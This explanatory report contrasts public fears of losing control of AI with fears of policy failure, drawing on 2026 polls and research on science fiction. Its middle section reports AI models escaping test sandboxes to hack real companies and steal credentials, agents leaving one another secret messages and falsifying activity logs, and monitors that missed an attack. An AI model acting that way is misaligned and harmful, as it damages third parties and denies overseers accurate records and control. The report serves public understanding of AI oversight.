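# Public fears of losing control of AI, fears of policy failure, and the case for demonstrating human control

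## What is the difference between fearing loss of control and fearing a policy failure?

Among the many people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI), some fear that AI systems will act against human wishes and that nobody will be able to stop them. Others fear more familiar failures, such as a legislature passing no law, a regulator never checking, or a company skipping a safety test. A person can hold both fears, and a survey question about "concern" over AI doesn't separate them.

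The two fears call for different answers. Governments and AI companies sometimes tell the public that a risk is under control, and sometimes let people watch someone limit an AI system or shut it off. Which approach does more good may depend on which fear the audience has and what they mean by "control".

### Three senses of "control"

In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, an American polling organisation, asked US adults how important various goals should be in their government's approach to AI. About eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be a priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

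Some of them may have had loss of control in mind, where AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Others may have thought of personal control, a say over whether and how AI enters their own lives. These respondents would want to be able to refuse an AI note-taker at the doctor's surgery, or to have a human review a rejected loan application. Still others may have meant democratic control, the power of elected governments and the public over those who build and use AI. They may simply dislike a few companies deciding for everyone how AI is built and used.

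AI can be under control in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system does exactly what the bank wants. The bank hasn't lost control of it, but applicants have no say in its use, and neither do voters if no law covers it. A country could also license every AI developer and let its citizens opt out of every AI product, and a licensed developer could still lose control of a system. Support for "human control" from a large majority therefore doesn't show which humans people want in charge, or of what.

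Specialists disagree about how much the term "loss of control" covers. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events, called it "poorly defined to date". According to the study, even a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails technically counts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two official definitions. The International AI Safety Report uses the term for general-purpose AI that nobody controls any longer, "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require that recovery be doubtful, and applies the term to the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model.

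Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to bring order to this by sorting scenarios according to how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. They arrived at three degrees:

- "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, though possible.
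- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, as in human extinction. It belongs among existential risks, meaning risks of extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues also quote, sets a much lower bar for loss of control, requiring only that a system operate beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. So two people can both say they fear losing control of AI while one pictures a misbehaving chatbot and the other pictures human extinction.

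### Four forms of policy failure

A policy failure is harm that occurs because an identifiable institution made no rule, designed a rule badly, did not enforce it or applied it wrongly. AI policy can fail in any of these four ways.

- No rule: the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI in September 2026, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local noted.
- A bad rule: a law makes AI companies report accidents but sets the threshold so high that serious ones fall below it.
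- An unenforced rule: a state requires safety reports, and nobody checks whether the companies comply.
- Harmful public use: a benefits office lets a faulty scoring system cut off payments to people who are entitled to them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) may be a real example of both the bad rule and the unenforced one. It took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists loss of control of a model among these incidents, but only where it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody died, and the law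 did not apply. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

People can disagree about whether that makes SB 53 a bad rule. A spokesperson for the state's emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

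### Who acts, who is to blame, and what anyone can undo

People who fear losing control of AI worry that a system will act and that people will respond too late or without effect. Fear of a policy failure is about what people do or neglect to do. The AI may be doing exactly what its operator told it to do, as when a benefits office's scoring system works as instructed and ruins a family.

Blame is easier to place for a policy failure than for a loss of control. People can blame a governor who vetoed a bill, an inspector who did not inspect, or a company that ignored a warning. People are also responsible for a loss of control, since somebody built and released the system. But they may say, sometimes truthfully, that they did not foresee what it would do, and the system itself cannot be voted out or fined.

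The fears also differ in what people think they could repair afterwards. Legislators can amend a law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. Loss of control, as the International AI Safety Report uses the term, cannot be corrected this way. The difference is still one of degree, because amending a law does not undo the deaths it caused, and the milder degrees of loss of control in Apollo's scheme are recoverable by definition.

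People who fear loss of control will want sealed test environments, off switches, training that makes models behave well, or slower development, while people who fear a policy failure will want a law, an inspector with legal powers, penalties, and perhaps a different government.

In practice the two fears overlap. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was meant to guard against loss of control by requiring AI companies to maintain a kill switch and submit to yearly outside audits. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response, which is a gap in policy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes an "accidental" kind of loss of control, in which societies depend on AI for so long that they can no longer decide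 together to switch it off. This could result from many ordinary policy failures, without any machine rebelling, so a person could reasonably fear loss of control because they expect governments to fail.

### One event in two frames: the break-ins of 2026

A frame is the story or angle someone uses to present or understand an issue. A series of break-ins during security tests in 2026 shows how much a frame can change people's understanding of the same facts.

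Before releasing a model, AI companies measure how well it can hack. In a common test, called "capture the flag", the model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Companies switch off the usual safeguards against hacking during these tests to see what the model can do without them. Irregular, an outside security firm, built such exercises for several companies, and some of its test environments were unintentionally connected to the open internet.

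Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three resulting break-ins in July and a fourth in September. In every case, Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

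The other companies' cases were similar. Google's Gemini guessed passwords in one break-in and used credentials from a public repository in two more (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Meta's model exploited a security flaw in another company's service (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

Journalists framed these events differently. Moon (2026) described an escape in the headline, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Kerns (2026) wrote under the headline *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the details pointed to human error. Gold's report opens with AI agents "going rogue" and a few lines later gives Meta's explanation, a misconfiguration by Irregular.

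Anthropic itself changed its explanation of the incidents within six weeks. In July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A "harness" is the software set-up around the model; "alignment" means that a model's behaviour fits what people want of it.) In September it published a longer assessment and withdrew the stronger claims. It now found two faults in the models: recklessness and biased reasoning, which is a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

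The evidence for the change came largely from experiments. Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 at chosen points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. Only unambiguous proof made it stop. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual outputs from the incident without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. This is the best support for the first reading, that a machine had ample evidence its surroundings were real and attacked anyway.

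That reading leaves out that people had instructed the models to attack, had told them something false about the internet and had not stated which systems were off limits. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. It also judged that the break-ins would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. People could still stop the models, and Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day its reviewers found the first suspicious records. In Apollo's terms, the break-ins look like deviations. They would count as loss of control under the Hawley-Blumenthal wording but not under the International AI Safety Report's.

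On the second reading, the problem was a misconfigured test and a lack of effective human oversight, meaning that a person can review, change or stop what an AI system does. One of Anthropic's break-ins happened in January, but the company did not find it until August. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, told Osmonbekov in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that she was surprised the companies had not been watching their models in real time. The public learned of Google's case from the press in September. The company had thought the hacks did not require disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). A wrong setting at a private firm becomes part of a policy failure only when no rule requires anyone to check the setting, watch the test or report the result.

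This account leaves out the models' behaviour. The misconfiguration did not determine what they did once they were online, since the research model stopped and Opus 4.7 continued. The stop may have been luck, because the research model kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns. Misconfiguration also cannot explain an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, where Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on an internet connection that the testers had given it on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. It fits OpenAI's case worst, because those models found an unknown software flaw and broke out through it. According to Mission Local, the agents also left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs.

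Better supervision might not have been enough either. When Anthropic replayed its incidents to new monitoring systems, the ones that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read the model's written reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A company could follow a rule requiring the second kind of monitoring and still miss the attack.

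### Reassurance and demonstration

Companies responded publicly to these events in two ways. One was reassurance, a statement that a risk is small or under control, which the audience must take on trust. Irregular's spokesperson, for example, told Sabin that "all known issues on our end were remedied and resolved weeks ago". That may well be true, but readers of the statement have no way to check.

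A demonstration of control is an act that lets others see people limiting, correcting or stopping an AI system, and that could have failed. The last condition matters most, because a test the company cannot fail gives the audience no more information than a promise. Anthropic partly met this standard when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran its newer models through it. The newer models took the severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, against about 80% for Mythos 5. These figures are unflattering, which is some reason to believe them. Anthropic also published the original Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine, but outsiders still have to trust its account of the reruns.

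Much then depends on what outside investigators may examine. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but limited the inquiry to 18 days of activity and had METR agree not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, Mission Local reported. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers conversations with staff and records from outside the period of the incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to build such checking into law by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and by giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

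## How many people fear losing control of AI, and what worries them more?

In polls from the past year, the share of Americans who fear that AI threatens humanity's survival ranges from about a quarter to almost three quarters, depending largely on the question asked. More Americans worry about what other people will do with AI, and very few voters count AI among the issues that matter most to them. At least four of these polls are from September 2026, when the break-ins were still in the news and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development of AI.

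### What Americans said in September

The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, drawn from a panel it recruits at random. Labow reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% too slowly. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, putting these two goals at the top of the list. Most also thought it highly important to limit environmental harm and to grow the economy, about half to promote innovation, and slightly fewer to compete with China. Respondents didn't have to choose between goals, so the poll can't show whether they would put human control or jobs first.

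Pollsters also asked how fast AI development should proceed, and the answers depended on the options offered. For the news outlet Politico, the London firm Public First gave 2,064 adults two options in an online poll between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% said that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue for its benefits. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offered four options. In that poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans also want to slow development but not stop it. Many people who chose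 a pause in the Politico poll would probably have accepted a slowdown if it had been an option.

### Why the figures range from 73% to 6%

Questions about human survival produce a wider spread. Besides the Politico and Quinnipiac polls, four surveys are useful here:

- YouGov (2026) questioned 1,099 adult US citizens between 31 March and 2 April.
- YouGov (2025) had put a different question about extinction to 1,128 citizens the previous August.
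- The American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, with results reported by Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
- Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) draws on more than 10,000 Americans, some of whose answers were in their own words.

| Kind of question | What respondents judged | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
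| Standalone, concern | That future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Standalone, size of risk | That advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk; 37% more than moderate | The Express Tribune, September 2026 |
| Standalone, concern | That AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov, spring 2026 |
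| Standalone, likelihood | That humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | Jain, early summer 2026 |
| Forced choice | Which is the greater concern, people using AI to do harm or autonomous AI agents doing it | 33% AI agents; 52% people | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Choice from a list | Up to three likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% robots or AI; 55% nuclear war | YouGov, August 2025 |
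| Ranking of issues | The voter's two top issues | 6% AI | Jain, early summer 2026 |
| Open-ended | Why AI is unsafe, in the respondent's own words | Mainly inaccuracy, malicious use, and too little control and regulation | Civiqs, 2025 |

A standalone question asks about only one danger. Respondents can say they're concerned without having to choose between dangers, so these questions tend to give the highest figures. But the questions differ a good deal in what they ask. Quinnipiac asked about something that "could potentially threaten" survival, and people may live through a threat. YouGov asked about the end of the human race on Earth, which is harder to say yes to.

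The answer options also affect the results. In YouGov's poll, 18% chose "not sure", while nearly everyone in Quinnipiac's took a side. If YouGov's unsure respondents had divided like the rest, its figure would have been about 54% instead of 45%, closing roughly a third of the gap between the two polls.

Some of the remaining gap could be a real change in opinion, since YouGov's fieldwork ended more than three months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March (55%) and September (53%), despite the summer's events. But opinion about AI's threat to human survival could still have shifted.

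The Politico figure depends on whether people who called the risk moderate are counted. In that poll, 17% of adults chose "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. News reports combined all three groups as "about two-thirds", but the total without the moderates is 37%. Landymore (2026) notes that 22% saw a very small risk or none, but his headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, is stronger than the poll supports, because a person can judge a risk moderate without being terrified of it. When YouGov let people tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI in a spring poll, 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared".

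The share falls to 27% when people are asked whether extinction is *likely*. People can worry about a disaster without thinking it likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, Politico that the risk is significant, and The Argument that extinction is unlikely.

Quinnipiac used a forced-choice question to ask whether respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and AI agents for 33%, while 2% volunteered that neither would happen and 12% had no opinion.

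The forced choice measures which of two fears comes first, so it doesn't show that only a third of Americans fear autonomous AI. Many people who picked human misuse were also concerned about survival. Even if everyone outside the 52% who picked misuse were among the 73% concerned about survival, the rest of that 73%, about a quarter of the sample, must have picked misuse. At a minimum, then, about half of those who picked misuse were also concerned about survival.

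Choosing from a list is like a forced choice with more options. In August 2025, YouGov listed eleven possible causes of extinction, and AI came fifth at 16%, behind nuclear war, climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). AI's 16% would exclude anyone who thought it a serious danger but ranked it fourth.

The lowest figure measures salience, or how important people think an issue is compared with others. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. About 2% thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, so roughly two thirds of the voters who care most about AI do not think extinction likely and presumably care for other reasons. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see an effect on their own lives, and that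 opinion can then change quickly. The poll predates the July disclosures and the September warnings, so the 6% may be out of date.

An open-ended question supplies no scenario, so respondents have to think of one. Two thirds of Americans in Civiqs' surveys did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave were that it gets things wrong, that bad actors can exploit it, and that it is not subject to enough control and regulation. Extinction was not among the main reasons. This is some evidence that closed questions bring to mind a fear that many people hold but don't usually think about. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the surveys date from 2025 and "not enough control" could mean control by a regulator or control over the AI itself.

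The standalone questions have the same ambiguity. Humanity's survival could be at risk from loss of control, if an AI system escapes its operators, but also from a government that uses an obedient system to design a weapon. The September CBS News poll asked more directly about loss of control, and most Americans said they worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

### Other worries: deepfakes, privacy, jobs and decisions made by machines

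In the spring poll, YouGov also asked about fifteen harms short of human extinction, showing each respondent a random ten. Each drew more concern than extinction, about which 45% were very or somewhat concerned. Misleading deepfakes and the erosion of privacy ranked highest, at 81% each, followed by the manipulation of human behaviour at 80%. The replacement of jobs concerned 76%, and the concentration of power in technology companies 74%. The reinforcement of social biases ranked lowest, at 65%.

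One item on that list, "a decline of human oversight in decision-making," bears directly on control. It concerned 80% of those who saw it, and 57% were *very* concerned, more than for any other harm except deepfakes. The phrase could describe people handing over one decision after another until nobody is checking, and nothing in it suggests a machine that breaks out or resists. A respondent could have been thinking of a hospital or a bank as easily as a rogue agent.

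Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten of the 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026 would let AI decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Between 45% and 54% would keep AI out entirely, depending on the decision. More would accept AI as an assistant, with 34% supporting this in hiring and 26% in parole. About three quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about them. The sample came from an online market-research firm and was not random, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gaps here are much larger.

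These answers concern personal control and human oversight, and people can give them without having any view about superintelligent machines. The same concerns may partly explain why eight in ten want AI "under human control".

Jobs are the other large worry, and it has grown. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in August 2024. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which asked a differently worded question about job opportunities, found a steeper rise, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

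Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, worries most about job loss. In an AP-NORC story that Fortune carried, he said he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. He also brought up the film "Terminator" and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A poll might have recorded a worry from him whether it asked about jobs, killer robots or his own say over AI.

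More people expect AI to harm society than expect it to harm them personally. In YouGov's spring poll, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, but only 28% expected them in their own lives. Nearly two thirds thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States. Among people in work, 41% thought it would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. This fits Jain's explanation of why so few voters rank AI among their top issues, since many expect it to harm other people.

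None of this shows that the public fears policy failure more than loss of control. Quinnipiac's forced choice was between autonomous agents and people who use AI to do harm, and misuse is not the same as policy failure. A fraudster who clones a voice is misusing AI, but it becomes a policy failure when, say, no law forbids it or the police don't enforce the law. The most relevant polls ask whether people want rules, and most do. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted as little as possible, to encourage innovation. But support for rules doesn't show which danger people have in mind, since someone afraid of rogue agents and someone afraid of careless companies would both support safety standards. A better question would make people choose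 between "AI systems will escape human control" and "governments will fail to make or enforce the rules".

### How opinion has changed since 2018

In June 2018, before chatbots became popular, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 82% agreed that robots and AI need careful management. That share is close to AP-NORC's eight in ten, although the questions differ. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about a future in which machines do almost every economically relevant task better than a typical person, and 12% thought the result would be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. This figure can't be compared with the 27% or the 45% from 2026 to show how much fear has grown, because the 2018 respondents chose a point on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

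A question repeated in the same words is a better guide to how opinion has changed. Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, and 38% in December 2022. By the summer of 2023 it had risen to 52%. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the rise coincided with many people trying a chatbot for the first time. The figure has barely moved since, at 51%, 50% and 52% in the following three summers. The share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9% over the whole period.

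General concern rose sharply once and then levelled off, but some attitudes kept shifting. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans cooled towards AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes. In surveys by Rutgers researchers, the share who called themselves angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026. Pew's question can miss such changes, because a person who was already "more concerned than excited" in 2023 and has since become furious gives the same answer. Its latest wave also ended on 28 June 2026, before the break-ins became public. The Pew, Gallup and Rutgers trends are about AI in general, so they provide little evidence of whether fear of losing control in particular has grown.

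Worry about technology, including AI, is growing in Britain. In 2026, 62% of Britons agreed with the statement "I fear that technological progress is destroying our lives", up seven points in a year and the highest share since Ipsos first asked in 1997 (Ipsos, 2026). Agreement has doubled since 2013. People tend to agree with statements that an interviewer puts to them, so the level is probably too high, but that tendency can't explain the rise. The statement also doesn't mention AI, so a parent worried about social media could agree with it. On AI itself, 35% of Britons thought it was having a positive impact on the world, down seven points from a year earlier, and 49% disagreed, up eight points. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reports growing worry.

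People in some countries are less worried about AI than Americans are. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. American polls are therefore a poor guide to how people elsewhere see AI, especially in countries like South Korea, where it seems to cause little alarm.

### Who worries most

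In the United States, Democrats are more worried than Republicans on most measures. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the Politico poll, 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters, though the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain". They differed more over pausing further development, which Harris voters favoured by 58% to 28% and Trump voters by 44% to 40%, according to Landymore. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans favoured human control.

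YouGov's list of extinction causes seems to reverse the pattern, with 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picking AI. This may well be because respondents could pick at most three causes, and 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Democrats were also much more likely to pick a pandemic. With about 400 Democrats and 300 Republicans in the sample, the six-point gap could also be due to chance.

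Party differences may not last. In late 2024 more Democrats (56%) than Republicans (45%) were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026 the Rutgers researchers found 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans confident, almost an exact swap. Overall confidence had hardly changed, so the swap was not visible in the national figure.

The pattern by age is less clear. People under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, and they were about twice as likely as over-65s to pick AI from YouGov's list of possible causes of human extinction (21% and 11%). Gallup also found that young adults cooled toward AI the most in 2026. But when YouGov asked about feelings in the spring, only 39% of under-30s chose "concerned", compared with 53% of over-65s, while 22% of under-30s and 5% of over-65s chose "excited". Perhaps younger adults expect AI to do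 both more good and more harm, and older adults are wary of it without having human extinction in mind. In Britain, Ipsos found the fear that technology is destroying people's lives equally common at every age.

Women are less hopeful about AI than men. In YouGov's spring poll, 23% of women expected it to have positive effects on society, compared with 39% of men, and 27% of women said they were scared, compared with 19% of men. In a Fox News (2026) poll of registered voters, 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable view of AI, among the highest shares of any group. When YouGov asked about extinction, however, nearly equal shares of women (17%) and men (16%) picked AI from its list.

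People who use AI are less pessimistic about it. An Economist poll by YouGov (2026) in March found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62% of those who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves. Dislike of AI may be what keeps these people from using it, so the gap doesn't show that trying it would ease their fears. In the Rutgers survey, half of all adults said they were worried about AI, and so did 48% of those who use it every day, which gives little support to the idea that familiarity calms people. Daily users also don't seem to know much more about AI. Although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how it works, compared with 59% of all adults, they got 49% right on a true-or-false test of twelve statements about AI, and the public as a whole got 48%.

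## Does science fiction cause the fear of losing control?

When Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, talked about having no control over AI, he brought up "Terminator", a film series in which a computer system called Skynet sets out to exterminate humanity. In a book passage quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018), Paul Scharre wonders whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the films.

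People who blame science fiction for the fear of losing control of AI may be making any of three claims. The first is that films and novels supply the images people use when they think about AI. The second is that fiction changes what people expect to happen. The third and boldest is that fiction causes the fear, so people who had never met these stories would be less afraid. The evidence is good for the first claim, mixed for the second and thin for the third.

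### Films supply the images

The most detailed evidence on images comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), which reports on interviews in Budapest with 60 students aged 19 to 23, half of them in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. None studied science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a negative and a positive future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student thought would really happen. They needed both questions because someone who describes a robot war may expect one, or may only be repeating the first story that came to mind.

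Students easily described bad futures, including uprisings, machine dictatorships and humans with nothing left to do. Many named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third used a title as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant. One student's whole answer about the distant negative future was "Like the Matrix!"

Students described good futures vaguely, hoping for better healthcare and safer countries but saying little about how these would work, or they described slight extensions of the present, such as smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. The 60 interviews contained only a few references to positive science fiction. More than half of the students said the negative future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories.

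Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction spontaneously, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. Students could be influenced by films they hadn't seen. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

It's less clear that films created the gap. People may find disasters easier to picture than a good life on any subject, and the interviews didn't cover another subject, such as medicine or climate change, for comparison. The students were also few, young and urban, so the proportions can't be generalized to the public.

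How often people mention films also depends on the question. Films seem to come to mind much less often when people are asked what AI is than when they are asked for a nightmare about it. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, asked people in Britain how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction.

One experiment shows that a film can shape people's ideas about robots. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and his robot helper, or a film of similar length without robots. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what a care robot could do, by about one point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later.

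Images from fiction can also have political effects when nobody takes the story literally. When New York's police acquired robot dogs from Boston Dynamics in 2020, many residents thought of the machines that hunt people in an episode of *Black Mirror*. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports that city council members mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the robots, and that the contract ended in April 2021. New Yorkers might have objected to police robots anyway, but the episode gave them a quick way to say what they disliked.

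### Few people treat the films as forecasts

Most of the Budapest students distinguished between what they could picture and what they expected. Only two of the 60 thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The most common view was that films exaggerate real problems. Students who described a machine takeover then said that something milder might happen, or that a full takeover was 100 to 200 years away. One said she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection didn't think it would happen like that.

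Fiction still had some influence on these expectations. Even students who rejected the plots got ideas from them about which problems to look out for, such as dependence on machines or loss of control. A few students found the films so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

By the second wave of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or an image generator. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair automated decisions. After using AI, some thought the films had exaggerated, but others reasoned that if a chatbot could already talk this well, the films might not be far off. The waves involved different students, so the interviews can't show how any one person's mind changed.

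Americans surveyed in spring 2020 also seemed to distinguish fiction from what they expected of AI. Nader and colleagues asked 1,222 of them what AI can do. About half said it could replace human jobs, and fewer than one in five said it could take over the world. Nearly half got information about AI from entertainment, and they were no more likely than the rest to believe AI could take over. But people may be poor judges of where their ideas come from, as suggested by the seven Budapest students who denied any influence and then cited science fiction.

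Nader and colleagues did find a link when they asked whether entertainment media depict AI realistically. Among those who said yes, 24% thought AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who said no. A gap that small between groups of 455 and 175 people could easily be chance. (The researchers report a statistically significant result, but their test appears to have included people who neither agreed nor disagreed.)

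Among respondents with a clear view, 83% of those who found the films realistic were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64% of those who found them unrealistic. This doesn't fit well with the idea that believing the films makes people afraid. One possible explanation is that respondents associated AI with helpful robots more often than with killer robots.

### Does watching films make people afraid?

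A survey that questions each person once can't establish that science fiction causes fear of losing control of AI, even if it finds that people who watch a lot of science fiction are more afraid. The films might have frightened them, but people who already worry about technology might also seek out such films or remember more of them. An interest in technology could lead people both to watch science fiction and to read alarming news. Screenwriters also borrow from existing fears, so a popular film may be partly a result of public fear.

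The correlation between watching science fiction and opposing AI doesn't always run in the same direction. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, writing on Good Authority, report that Americans who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But in *Artists or art thieves*, a survey of 1,035 Americans, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI image generators. People who like stories about future machines may also like some of those machines.

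The British survey allows a different check. Cave and colleagues showed people eight statements about what AI might do, four hopeful and four frightening, and asked whether they had heard each idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and how likely it was. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the levels are history, but the pattern is still informative. These are the results for the four fears:

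| What AI might do | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant on machines, which replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Please people so well that they prefer its company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Enhance human bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

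Well-known stories about AI don't cause much more concern than obscure ones, as they should if hearing a story made people afraid of it. Few people had heard that humans might come to prefer the company of AI, yet it worried as many people as the idea of being replaced. Most people evidently needed to read the idea only once to dislike it. People did think familiar ideas were more likely to come true, which fits the claim that stories affect expectations, but they may also hear more about things that really are more likely.

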